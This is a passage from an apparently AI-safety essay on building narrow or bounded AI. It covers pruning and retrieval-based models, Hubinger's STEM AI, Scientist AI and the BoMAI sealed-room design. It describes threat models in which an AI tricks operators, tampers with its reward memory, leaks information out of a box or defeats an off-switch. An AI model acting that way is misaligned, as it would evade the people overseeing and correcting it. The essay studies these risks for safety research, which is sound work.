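The 2015 plan depends on being able to teach a learner one speciality without the rest. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, examined when this is possible. They began by observing that the best current models at mathematics and coding can also answer questions about Roman history and home cooking. One possible reason is that a network can learn some skills efficiently only after it has learned simpler ones.

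They tested this with an artificial task based on parity. A parity problem asks whether a group of bits (ones and zeros) contains an odd number of ones. Here is a small version with six bits and two groups:

- The bits are 1 1 0 1 0 1.
- Group A consists of positions 1, 4 and 6, which hold 1, 1 and 1. Three is odd, so the answer for A is 1.
- Group B consists of positions 2, 3 and 5, which hold 1, 0 and 0. One is odd, so the answer for B is also 1.
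- The combined task asks for the parity of both groups together. There are four ones, so the answer is 0.

Extra bits at the front of the input indicate which group or groups to use, but the network has to learn which positions belong to each group. A network that can already solve A and B can solve the combined task by adding the two answers and checking whether the total is odd or even. Without those simpler skills, partial progress gives it almost no help, because knowing five of the six bits still gives only a 50 per cent chance of guessing the answer.

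The real experiment used 64 bits and four groups of four, so the composite task depended on 16 bits. There are 635,376 ways to choose four positions from 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. When the training data included the four simple tasks as well as the composite one, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task within 2 billion samples, most of them within about 200 million. None of the 40 learned it within 2 billion samples when trained on the composite task alone. The successful networks were trained on fewer composite examples, because four-fifths of their data came from the simple tasks.

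A likely explanation is that an early layer computes the four small parities and a later layer combines them. Networks with two hidden layers did learn faster than networks with one, even when both had about the same number of adjustable weights. But 19 of 40 networks with a single hidden layer also learned the composite task from the mixed data, so combining results across layers may not explain the whole benefit.

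Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and do not know how strong the effect is in real domains. Developers can train a self-driving car without a broad collection of text, for example. The simple tasks were also all parts of the composite one, so the experiment supports teaching a specialist the prerequisites of its speciality, but not unrelated subjects such as Roman history. For the enzyme system, this might mean studying single mutations before combinations of them. Drexler's plan would have a problem if a prerequisite fell within a forbidden subject, for instance if a system could learn to plan experiments efficiently only after studying how people make plans.

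### Cutting a skill out of a general network

If a speciality is too hard to learn on its own, developers could train a general network and keep only the part they want. This would be easy if each skill had its own set of neurons. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two unrelated families of parity tasks, then tried to keep one family and remove the other by pruning neurons. They switched off each neuron in turn, measured how much this changed the error on the wanted task, and removed the neurons with the smallest effect first.

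Performance on the wanted task often fell quickly during pruning, but 1,000 further steps of training could restore it. That was too little training to learn the task from nothing, so some of the original machinery must have survived. A little training often brought back some of the unwanted skill too, even after the researchers had pruned as much as they could without ruining the wanted one. How much the two skills overlapped depended heavily on the random starting values of the weights, and in some networks they separated well.

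To pull them apart more reliably, the researchers trained the network further on the wanted task with a penalty called the group lasso. Training then tries to make this sum small:

error on the wanted task + λ · (sum over neurons of the square root of the neuron's summed squared weights)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose two neurons each have weights of 3 and 4. Each adds √(9 + 16) = 5 to the penalty, for a total of 10. If one neuron had all the weight, with the same total of squares, the penalty would be √50, or about 7.1. The penalty therefore tends to concentrate a skill in a few neurons and shrink the others to zero. After 10,000 steps of training with this penalty, the researchers could prune the parity networks harder without losing the wanted task, and they could not recover the unwanted one at any level of pruning. But they retrained the networks only briefly,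 and a network with enough neurons left could presumably relearn the lost task from a full set of examples.

They then compared pruning with distillation and training from scratch as ways to make small, specialised networks for more natural tasks. Distillation here has its ordinary machine-learning meaning of training a small "student" network to match the output probabilities of a large "teacher". (Drexler's distillation is meant to discard the original system's knowledge of the world.) The first comparison used images of handwritten even digits. It started from a general network with two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons, which recognised all ten digits with 98.7 per cent accuracy. Every specialised network had to reach 97 per cent. Pruning needed less data than the other two methods for a given network size, and only aggressive pruning could consistently reach 97 per cent with fewer than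 25 hidden neurons.

In the second comparison, the researchers pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, and retrained it on Python documents. For a given size and amount of new data, the pruned models predicted code substantially better than models trained from scratch or distilled from an 8-billion-parameter teacher. This helps anyone who already has a general model, but the comparison does not count the enormous amount of text used to make that model.

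Choosing which parts to prune made little difference after further training. In one run, the researchers removed half the neurons and a fifth of the channels that carry information between layers, and about 5,400 training steps brought the model back to its original prediction error of about 1.3. A model that had lost the same number of parts at random reached 1.301 at the same point. This fits the view that there are no separate "Python neurons" to preserve. However, the importance scores used to guide the pruning were rough estimates. Their correlation with the measured effect of removing a part was 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for channels, so the choice of channels was nearly random.

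Michaud and colleagues did not test what the pruned digit and Python networks could still do outside their specialities, which is the main gap in the case for pruning as a route to safety. A pruned Llama that writes good Python may also retain a good deal of knowledge about people.

The three researchers end by asking whether a model's apparent generality comes from a very large collection of separate skills or from one unified algorithm. If it comes from separate skills, developers could in principle copy out the ones they need, but there might be no compact general learner to distil, as Drexler's plan requires. If it comes from one algorithm, Drexler's learner could exist, but every specialist that reasons well would contain the whole algorithm, along with its capacity to learn everything else.

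### Language models that look facts up

Language models learn facts and reasoning from the same text, so they are a natural place to test whether the two can be separated. *Cognitive Core*, a page from the small software project MegaContext, credits the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with the idea of a "cognitive core", a compact model that reasons while its factual knowledge is stored elsewhere. The blogger Sean Goedecke says the attraction is that such a model might run on a phone all day at almost no cost and look up the facts it needs with a quick search. He also gives the main objection, that reasoning may itself require a lot of background knowledge.

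Some researchers have built models along these lines. Unlike models whose training text leaves out one subject or stops at a past date, these read about everything but get no reward for memorising the facts. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) introduced a version that kept facts in a database as simple relations, such as Darwin, birthplace, Shrewsbury. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, let the database hold any short stretch of text. Their method works as follows:

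1. A large model marks the facts in 60,000 documents and writes a question for each one. In "Darwin was born in Shrewsbury", it marks "Shrewsbury" and might ask where Darwin was born.
2. Smaller models learn to do the same and mark up the rest of the training text.
3. The new model trains on this text. It learns to predict the ordinary words and to signal when a fact is due, but its training score ignores the fact itself.
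4. It also learns to produce an internal state at each signal that matches the corresponding question. In use, this state serves as the search query, and the nearest fact in the database goes straight into the text.

The models were small, with 135 million and 360 million parameters. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, the larger one scored 21.2 per cent with lookup and 0.7 without, while an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same Wikipedia text scored 0.3. On TriviaQA, a broader quiz, the new model scored 31.4 with lookup and 6.0 without, while the ordinary model scored 7.5. Most of the facts were stored outside the weights, much as Drexler predicted for a system trained with a good outside tool. But the separation was incomplete, since the new model still got 27.4 per cent right without lookup on a test of finishing factual statements, against 46.3 for the ordinary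 model.

Scores on standard tests of language understanding stayed about the same. This is encouraging, but models this small do little multi-step reasoning, so it remains unclear whether a capable reasoner could do without the facts.

A database makes it easier to limit a system's knowledge because people can read it and delete entries. Feldman and colleagues added facts about invented authors, then deleted the facts about some of them. On questions about the deleted authors, a statistical test could not distinguish the model's answers from those of a model that had never trained on them, and its other abilities did not suffer. The deletion lasts only until someone puts the entries back, and it covers only what the annotators mark as a fact. A birthplace is easy to mark, but the knowledge that people get suspicious when a story changes is implicit in millions of ordinary sentences, and a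 model that predicts those sentences well will probably absorb it.

A model that knows few facts also has to recognise when it needs to look one up. Forcing Feldman's models to look something up before answering raised their scores by up to 9.3 points. *Evolve* (2026) argues that small models are poor judges of what they don't know, so its system, built around a model of 2 to 7 billion parameters, supplies reference material for every factual question. In strict mode, the system also instructs the model to ignore anything it remembers. That knowledge is still in the model, though, and a different instruction could lead the model to use it.

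Another approach is to change the training text to improve a small model's reasoning. Saponati, in *synth pretrain very small reasoning models*, reports that artificial text improved reasoning in very small models even when another very small model wrote it. He calls this a first step towards a cognitive core. It is still unclear how much of the gain came from new material, how much from presenting old material better, and how much from the student learning to imitate the model that wrote the text. The last possibility is a worry for a developer who wants an ignorant learner, because the student may pick up more than reasoning.

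### What disappears with the facts

Knowledge and reasoning are difficult to measure separately. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) proposes getting a quick answer from a model and then a considered one, treating the first as recall and the second as recall adjusted by reasoning. But a model that thinks for longer may also recall more. Reading its written reasoning is not enough to tell recall from reasoning, because several studies surveyed in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) found that such explanations can misrepresent how a model reached its answer.

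A more direct method is to damage a model's memory and see what else stops working. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) did this at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. Their method depends on how sharply a model's error rises after a small change to its weights in a particular direction. If the model uses those weights for many kinds of text, the error rises on nearly all of them. Changing the weights that store one memorised passage raises the error sharply on that passage but hardly at all elsewhere, so the average effect over a lot of text is small. The researchers removed the directions with the smallest average effect from three late layers of OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion parameters. The share of memorised training passages that the model could recite exactly fell from 99.9 to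 3.4 per cent.

They then retested the model on other tasks:

| Kind of task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edited model could still reason logically and use supplied facts, which is what a cognitive core would need. Its arithmetic declined more than its factual memory. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original and correctly found 80 and 160, but then added the three numbers to get 220 instead of 260. On a harder set of multiple-choice questions, its mathematics score fell from 23.4 to 15.8 per cent, while its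 computer science score barely changed.

Merullo and colleagues don't know whether the model had memorised its sums or whether precise calculation uses weights that little else depends on. Either way, the loss may result from how this particular model learned. *HRM-Text* (2026) describes a compact model that does well on mathematics benchmarks after far less exposure to facts than large models get, although its developers have not yet connected it to an outside store of knowledge. An enzyme system could also use a calculator.

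The edit is less promising as a way to keep a model ignorant of dangerous information. It preserved at least 74 per cent of the original score on questions answered from memory, and the losses fell mostly on rare facts. Accuracy on who runs a given company dropped by 78 per cent, while accuracy on common facts, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points. Much strategically relevant knowledge consists of common facts. A model edited this way could be unable to name a company's chief executive but still know that companies have executives who read reports and can order someone to turn off a computer.

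## An AI trained only on science and mathematics

Developers could keep a model from learning about executives and off-switches by training it only on material that never mentions them. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described such a plan, called STEM AI, in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, methods for examining a network's internal workings, to check that the model isn't processing information about anything outside its sandbox. Such a system might solve very hard technical problems without having learned enough about people to trick them. Kumar and Garrabrant had described the danger of an AI tricking people a year earlier.

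### Hubinger's four criteria

Hubinger judged each proposal on two kinds of alignment and two kinds of competitiveness. A proposal has outer alignment if a model that did perfectly on its training objective would behave as people want, and inner alignment if training produces a model that pursues this objective and not some other one. Training competitiveness is how the cost of building the system compares with that of other advanced AI. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system can do what people wanted an advanced AI for.

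He expected STEM AI to fail on outer alignment. A perfect solver of engineering problems would benefit from extra computing power and from staying switched on, and pursuing these would bring it into conflict with people. The system might still be safe overall if developers could prevent such behaviour in practice, and he thought its lack of models of humans could make this much easier.

On inner alignment, Hubinger warned that a sandbox is not enough, because a model that reasons only about permitted subjects may create another model that reasons about the rest. Suppose the enzyme company asks a STEM AI for a program to forecast assay results, and the AI uses statistics to write a general learning algorithm. The AI has never reasoned about technicians, but the program may learn about them from the laboratory's data.

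Hubinger suggested two remedies. Developers could prevent the model from running any internal search for options that score well on some objective, or they could ensure that any such search is myopic. He raised a difficulty with the first remedy when he discussed a related proposal: a model that can identify the best action in a given situation probably has to search for it. Many engineering questions take this form, such as which wing shape has the least drag.

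He left open whether this approach would meet the bar for training competitiveness. That depends on how hard science is for machine learning compared with language or robotics, and in 2020 he could only point to early progress in theorem proving and protein folding.

Performance competitiveness was one of Hubinger's biggest worries about STEM AI, because a system confined to technical problems can't do most of the jobs people might want an AI for. It might cure major diseases, though, and he thought the economic gains could exceed those from any other kind of advanced AI. Those gains might give its owners enough of a lead to invest heavily in aligning more general systems. But STEM AI was the only one of his proposals that could not do alignment research itself, since its safety comes from never thinking about people, including how to align an AI with them. It could therefore make powerful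 AI easier to build without making it easier to control. Hubinger considered directing it towards whole-brain emulation, the running of a detailed copy of a brain on a computer, but he was unsure that this would help, and it would also give the system a human brain to study.

### What a physics paper reveals

How ignorant a STEM AI would be depends on how abstract its training material is. Suppose its developers use physics papers, one of which reports the lifetime of a particle. The equations contain nothing about people, but the rest of the paper does:

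- **Names.** Forty authors sign the paper. Across thousands of papers, each name appears, recurs for a few decades and stops, so the authors are evidently things that work in groups and do not last.
- **Dates.** The journal received the paper in March, a revised version in June, and accepted it in July. Somebody read it, wanted changes and could have turned it down.
- **Funding.** The authors thank a government agency and give a grant number. Other papers mention projects that ended when the money did.
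- **Instruments.** The detector came from a named company, and the analysis ran on a computer cluster that was down for maintenance for two weeks.
- **Citations.** The authors cite themselves generously and call a rival's result "difficult to reconcile" with theirs. They also cite the retraction of a paper whose author had made up the data, which shows that people can be fooled and roughly how long it takes them to notice.

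A model that combined these would know about people, computers and institutions that can stop a project, and that covers most strategically relevant knowledge.

Developers could strip all of this out and keep only the measurements, but those would still carry traces of people. The physicist Richard Feynman recounted that after Robert Millikan published a slightly low value for the charge of the electron, later values crept upwards over the years when they should have jumped to the right answer. Physicists looked harder for mistakes when their number was far above Millikan's than when it was close to his. Even a bare list of results in order of publication is therefore evidence of how people defer to one another. Units can carry traces of people too, since the candela, the standard unit of luminous intensity, reflects the sensitivity of the human eye.

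Formal proofs, which are written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step, reveal much less about people. Developers could delete the comments and rename any theorem that bears a person's name. The choice of theorems would still reveal something, because people have proved only a tiny and peculiar selection of the infinitely many true statements. Competition problems reveal more, because their setters like to use the current year, so 2024 and 2025 appear far more often than 2311. The checker's output can also give the system information about the computer it runs on. In *h1* (2026), which tests an automatic theorem prover, every attempt at one problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős ran into Lean timeouts. A system that received such errors could infer that something with limited time was running its work.

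These are weak clues. An able system might conclude from them that someone had chosen its problems, but working out what would persuade that person could take it much longer. However, part of the theory of deception is mathematics. In 1950 the mathematician Harold Kuhn analysed a poker game with three cards. If the first player checks, a second player who holds the lowest card should bet a third of the time, although the bet can win only if the other player folds. A system could learn that optimal play can include bluffing without knowing anything about humans. Developers could leave out game theory, but a system that was good enough at mathematics could rediscover it.

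### What AlphaZero and AlphaFold started with

Some narrow systems are already far better than people at one kind of work. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) learned chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, by playing against itself. Its developers gave it the rules, a way to represent the board, a search procedure and thousands of specialised processors, but no human games. It started with random moves and trained its network to predict which moves the search would favour and who would win. In chess it played 44 million training games in about nine hours. It then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, winning 155 and losing 6.

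AlphaZero could learn chess without data from people because the rules are a complete and exact model of the game and every game ends with a definite result. In an enzyme laboratory, nobody can write down the rules for how a new protein will behave, results are uncertain, and each experiment takes days.

AlphaFold had to learn from data that people had collected. The 2020 version learned from about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had worked out by experiment over several decades. It also used large databases of related sequences, because positions that mutate together often touch in the folded protein. The designers built some knowledge of geometry into the network as well. The data did not describe people, apart from faint traces such as the extra attention biologists pay to proteins involved in human disease.

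Both systems lack general knowledge because they have no way to acquire it. They also lack the kind of reasoning a STEM AI is supposed to have. AlphaFold, for example, cannot read twenty measurements of an unfamiliar enzyme and suggest why three of them look wrong.

### Specialised theorem provers

Mathematics is a better test because it requires long chains of reasoning and Lean can check a proof as reliably as the rules of chess determine who won a game. A program can therefore practise alone, and *LAMP* (2026) describes how the system HyperTree Proof Search applied AlphaZero's style of training to theorem proving. But such a program needs good problems to practise on, which the rules of logic do not provide.

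DeepMind's AlphaProof, which in 2024 solved three problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, was trained on problems that came from people. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), a version of Gemini, Google's general language model, translated about a million human-written problems into Lean, producing about 80 million formal statements. The prover itself was fairly small. *AI for Mathematics* (2026) says it had 3 billion parameters and had earlier been trained on 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text) and 300,000 examples of proof steps. For an especially hard problem, AlphaProof trained further on variants of that problem. A developer of STEM AI might accept having a general model prepare the problems and a narrow one solve them, though the problems would still reflect what people find interesting.

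General models soon caught up. In 2025 an experimental general-purpose model from OpenAI solved five of the six Olympiad problems in ordinary mathematical prose (*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, 2026). Writing proofs in Lean was harder for such models. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared several systems on a new set of Olympiad-style problems and on the 2025 Putnam competition, in which the median undergraduate scored 2 points out of 120. Some of the Putnam results for other systems came from those systems' developers.

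| System | What writes the proofs | Putnam problems solved, of 12 | Harder Olympiad-style problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | Specialised prover | 0 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | General model | 0 | 3.3% |
| Hilbert | Gemini with Goedel-Prover-V2 | 4 | 6.6% |
| Aristotle | System with specialised proving parts | 9 | 20.0% |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | General models with tools | 12 | 43.3% |
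| LEAP | Gemini 3.1 Pro with tools | 12 | 56.7% |

LEAP has Gemini break a theorem into smaller claims, try to prove each one, read Lean's error messages and try again. It keeps every proved claim for later use. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) used Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent, and its developers point out that they can improve the system just by swapping in a better general model.

On the easier Olympiad-style problems, Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 10.0 per cent when it had 128 separate tries, and 6.6 per cent when it had one try and up to 20 corrections based on error messages. Gemini went from 20.0 to 36.6 per cent. Learning from mistakes is much of what people mean by reasoning, and the specialist was worse at it. Specialised provers such as this one are usually language models fine-tuned on proofs, so their poor use of feedback cannot come from never having read about people. Kung and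 colleagues cite two other benchmarks on which specialised provers often beat general models.

General models did even better on unsolved problems. *OEIS Open* (2026) tested them on 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30 per cent, GPT-5.5 26 per cent and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22 per cent. AlphaProof Nexus, which combines a general language model with specialised proving, had resolved 9 per cent of the same set at a similar cost. One possible reason is that specialised provers do less well on unfamiliar kinds of problem, a weakness *LAMP* also mentions.

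The major results of 2026 also came from general models. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) describes how an OpenAI model solved a long-standing geometry problem of Erdős's. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians verified it with several proof-checkers. In December a team of agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions about class groups. These groups measure how far a number system departs from having only one way to factorise each number into primes. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) explains that, according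 to the new result, one part of these groups has an average size of exactly 2 across a family of number systems.

### Could a narrow system have done the same?

These results show that a general model can do such mathematics, but not that the mathematics requires general knowledge. No developer appears to have trained a purely technical model on the same scale. The companies that could afford to do so make money from models that do many jobs, so they have little reason to build one that does only mathematics. General models would therefore lead the field even if their knowledge of cooking and politics contributed nothing to their proofs.

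Broad training may help, partly because much of mathematics exists only in prose. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. A model could be trained on that literature alone, but it would also pick up the names, dates and grants it contains.

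Another reason is that a mathematician can guide a general model in English. Torres notes that Alpöge's proof took months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude. A model that knows little about people might struggle to understand a request like "try something less fiddly". However, most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, so a lot of mathematics seems to need little guidance.

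Broad training might also teach simpler skills that mathematical reasoning depends on, as in the parity experiments of Michaud and colleagues. Nobody knows whether any of these skills lie outside mathematics.

A fair test would compare two models with the same design and computing budget. One would train on everything, and the other only on technical material from which developers had removed as many references to people as they could. Both would then practise with Lean and attempt the same open conjectures. If the technical model did nearly as well, Hubinger's proposal would look much more practical than it does on present evidence. Researchers could run a small version first, although a small model may not reason well enough to show the difference.

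### The argument for bounded AI

*Bounded AI might be viable* (2025), written by Mateusz at the research group Convergence Analysis, defends the broader claim that useful abilities can come without dangerous ones. It assumes a world in which a pause on AI and a full solution to alignment both look unlikely. Developers could still aim for a "Goldilocks zone", where a system is strong enough in its domain to deliver much of the benefit of superintelligence but too weak elsewhere to cause a catastrophe. If they are unsure whether a system is in that zone, they also need to be able to interrupt it in time.

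One example is a laboratory assistant that reads the literature, designs searches for new drugs and tests candidates on cells. A trustworthy outside party checks every experiment before the assistant runs it. The assistant should not model human psychology well or know enough about computers to copy itself elsewhere. It is roughly a more independent version of the enzyme system, and the literature it reads would contain all the leaks in the physics paper.

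Mateusz offers several reasons to think such a system is possible. An AI can gain some abilities before others. OpenAI's o1 model could answer PhD-level questions but could not play perfect noughts and crosses, even after someone explained how. Early language models knew a great deal yet had little economic effect, because people had to do a lot of work to fit them into each job. A model for drug research does not need training on politics, and AlphaFold already provides large benefits without threatening anyone.

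The first two reasons are weaker now than when the post was written. It cited a view that language models had not yet done anything important, and less than two years later one of them helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. An accidental gap in a general model's abilities offers little protection, because the next version may close it. A gap that developers create by choosing the training data is more promising. AlphaFold supports this idea for a system that answers one kind of question, but it is much weaker evidence about an assistant that has to read, plan and recover from failed experiments.

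Mateusz acknowledges that the zone may not exist. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which suggests that intelligence has a common core. However, dyslexia and dyscalculia each impair one ability and leave general intelligence intact. Like Drexler, Mateusz notes that a limited model may become more capable as part of a larger system.

A commenter asked how the proposal differed from corrigibility, which means making an AI accept correction and shutdown. Mateusz replied that bounded systems would not be powerful enough to need full corrigibility. The commenter also doubted that people would be content with bounded systems, and said that persuading the leading laboratories would only help until others caught up. The commenter therefore thought a limited AI was worth building mainly to carry out a "pivotal act", one large intervention that prevents anyone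 from building a dangerous AI. Ideally, this AI would reason very well in a narrow domain and badly about taking over the world, but the commenter thought that combination would be hard to achieve with present understanding. Mateusz agreed that a pivotal act was roughly the aim, and hoped that the kinds of AI in use could change how people weigh the risks and benefits.

The commenter's doubt about separating the two kinds of reasoning is the more serious technical objection. Neither AlphaFold nor the general models of 2026 resolves it, because AlphaFold does not reason in this sense and nobody tried to keep the general models narrow.

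### Knowledge without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, takes nearly the opposite approach with Scientist AI, a proposed system with broad knowledge but no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the proposal, and also lists narrow knowledge, limited actions and a short planning horizon as ways to reduce the danger from an AI agent. In Scientist AI, a world model generates theories to explain data, and a second part uses those theories to answer questions, giving each answer a probability. Developers would train the system to explain what people do, whereas an ordinary language model learns to imitate them. To keep it from acquiring goals, they would make its training objective independent of its effects on the real world.

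Suppose the enzyme company asks each system about a new protein. A STEM AI could estimate how fast the protein breaks down plastic. A Scientist AI could also estimate how likely the company is to release it carelessly and how many people would lose their water supply if it broke down the pipes. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates the harm an agent's next action might do and blocks the action if the risk is too high. They also want it to help with research on safer AI, which Hubinger thought a STEM AI could not do.

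Scientist AI therefore avoids the main drawback of narrowness, but its safety depends entirely on its lack of goals, because it has all the strategically relevant knowledge that a STEM AI is meant to lack. Someone could ask it which of a thousand plans is most likely to defeat an off-switch, carry out that plan, and repeat the process. Bengio and colleagues warn that some people may deliberately deploy AI systems that try to preserve themselves. If the same person stole a STEM AI and gave it a goal, they would have an agent that was very good at chemistry but still had to learn how people behave.

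## Agents whose goals end with a short episode

Hubinger relied mainly on a STEM AI's ignorance to make it safe, and suggested a myopic search as an extra safeguard. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, rely on the short horizon. Their agent, Boxed Myopic AI (BoMAI), may learn whatever it can about people, computers and the outside world, but its goal covers only one session with one person in a sealed room. They argue that even an omniscient version would keep working on its task, because power outside the room would not help it achieve that goal.

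BoMAI is a reinforcement learning agent, which means that it looks for the actions that bring it the most numerical reward. The usual worry about such agents is that a very capable agent could earn more by seizing control of whatever supplies the reward than by doing its work. It would then have a reason to get rid of anyone who might interfere.

### One session in the room

If the enzyme company used BoMAI, a session would go like this:

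1. A human operator enters the room, the door locks and an episode begins.
2. BoMAI prints some text on a screen, such as a protein sequence and reasons to expect it to work.
3. The operator enters a reply and a reward between 0 and 1.
4. BoMAI and the operator continue in this way for a fixed number of turns.
5. If the operator asks to leave early, the computer records a reward of 0 for each remaining turn and ends the episode. Only then does the door open.

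BoMAI chooses its actions to get the most reward in the current episode. It can't affect anything outside until the door opens, and by then it has received all of that episode's reward. It might be able to persuade the operator to buy it a thousand processors, but they would arrive too late to increase that reward. It also has no reason to win the operator's trust for next week, because it doesn't consider next week's rewards when choosing its actions now.

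The room has to block every other route by which information could escape. Cohen and colleagues put the operator in a glass chamber inside two concrete boxes. There is a near-vacuum around the chamber and another between the boxes, and a metal cage stops radio waves. The operator types by blocking laser beams and so never touches the computer. If air leaks into either vacuum, the apparatus erases the computer's memory and blows itself up. They also consider whether the operator could signal to someone outside by blocking neutrinos, but a person blocks only about one every few years.

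BoMAI senses only what the operator enters, but Cohen and colleagues expect a sufficiently advanced agent to infer that there is a world outside. Their design therefore doesn't depend on the agent staying unaware of that world, and it doesn't limit the agent's reasoning.

### How BoMAI learns

BoMAI starts with a huge collection of world models. Each is a program that takes everything that has happened so far, plus BoMAI's next action, and gives probabilities for the operator's next reply and reward. Each model has a weight, which is the probability that it is the true one, and the weights add up to 1. After each turn BoMAI updates them by Bayes' rule:

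new weight = old weight × (probability the model gave to what happened) ÷ (weighted average of the probabilities all the models gave)

Suppose there are only two models, each with a weight of 0.5. One gave the reward that arrived a probability of 0.8, and the other gave it 0.2. The average is 0.5, so their new weights are 0.8 and 0.2. At the start of each episode, BoMAI takes the model with the highest weight and plans the actions that would earn the most reward in that episode if that model were true.

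An agent that always follows its best current plan may never discover better ones, but trying things at random could be dangerous. BoMAI instead hands some episodes over to a human mentor, a different person from the operator, who chooses all the actions while BoMAI learns from the results. The probability that it does so is

p = min(1, η × expected information gain)

where η is a constant that the designers choose. The information gain measures how much BoMAI expects the mentor's episode to change its weights, both for its world models and for its guesses about how the mentor behaves.

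Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI needs the mentor less and less. In any episode it can expect to learn at least p times the information gain from exploring. That gain is at least p/η, so BoMAI can expect to learn at least p²/η. It starts with finite uncertainty, so there is only a finite amount to learn. The expected sum of p² over all episodes is therefore finite, so p falls towards zero.

They also prove that BoMAI's predictions become accurate in the limit, for its own episodes and for the mentor's, and that it earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. They expect it to do far better than the mentor, because people miss much of what they could learn from their own observations. If the operator typed in enough data about cancer, for example, BoMAI might propose treatments the mentor would never have thought of.

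These results require the true world to be among BoMAI's models. One way to ensure this is to include every world a computer program could describe, but BoMAI would then have to simulate the entire world along with a vast number of alternatives, which no real computer could do. Cohen and colleagues present BoMAI as a theoretical design whose safety features might carry over to practical systems, and compare it to the simple game-playing algorithm that came long before AlphaZero.

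### A reward stored in memory

The locked door protects people only if BoMAI believes that its rewards are final when the door opens. BoMAI has to learn where rewards come from, and at least two explanations would fit its experience. In an "operator model", the reward is the number that the operator enters. In a "memory model", it is the number that ends up in a particular cell of the computer's memory. If nobody has tampered with that cell, the two models have always made the same predictions, so BoMAI can't learn which is right from more sessions of the same kind.

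They can lead to very different plans. If BoMAI used the memory model, it might trick the operator into starting a process after leaving the room that eventually overwrites the cell with a 1. Under that model, the change would count as reward for the current episode, so BoMAI would have a reason to influence the outside world.

Cohen and colleagues guard against this by giving less initial weight to models that need a lot of memory during an episode. Each model is a Turing machine, or idealised computer, with unlimited memory for calculations between episodes but only ℓ cells of working memory during one. Its initial weight is proportional to

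β^ℓ

where β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, a model that needs ten extra cells starts with about a thousandth of the weight, other things being equal.

A program that implements the operator model only has to keep track of the room during an episode. It can treat the outside world as frozen and work out afterwards what happened there. Before a program that implements the memory model can output the reward, it has to predict what the operator will do after leaving and how this will affect the cell. That should take more working memory. Since the evidence doesn't favour either model, the memory penalty can make the operator model score better.

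The safety theorem depends on this being true in general. Cohen and colleagues call a world model benign if the rewards it predicts don't depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in the same episode. They assume that any model that is almost perfectly accurate but not benign needs more working memory than the true model. Given this assumption, they prove that as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles permanently on benign models approaches 1.

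They offer some evidence for the assumption from a public leaderboard of reinforcement learning programs. For each of ten simulated tasks, they found the smallest neural network among the programs that scored above the median. In a pendulum task, where three numbers describe the state, that network's widest layer had 8 units. In a task with a two-legged walker on difficult ground, where 24 numbers describe the state, it had 1,600. This suggests that larger environments need more memory, but the theorem needs a more specific claim, that modelling a room plus its effects on the outside world takes more memory than modelling the room alone. They found no existing data on that claim.

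The assumption also covers only models that are almost perfectly accurate. Any agent that people could build would use rough models, and a rough model of a memory cell might well be smaller than a rough model of a human operator. A harsher penalty also reduces the initial weight of the true model. The proven limit on how much BoMAI explores loosens as that weight shrinks, so BoMAI might need its mentor for much longer.

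### When the operator leaves

The theorem does not give the number of episodes BoMAI needs before it becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues give only an informal argument about the period before that. They expect BoMAI to learn quickly from its mentor's episodes that opening the door ends the rewards, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This is plausible for an agent that starts with no knowledge, but a language model trained on much of the web would know a great deal about the outside world before its first episode.

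Another problem is that BoMAI earns its reward by convincing the operator. Nobody can run an assay in the glass chamber, so the operator gives the highest score to the enzyme that sounds most convincing. Cohen and colleagues accept this but don't consider it dangerous, because people can keep experimenting with an agent that has no goals outside the room. If a proposal proves faulty, a better-informed team can go in and ask for the strongest argument against the next one.

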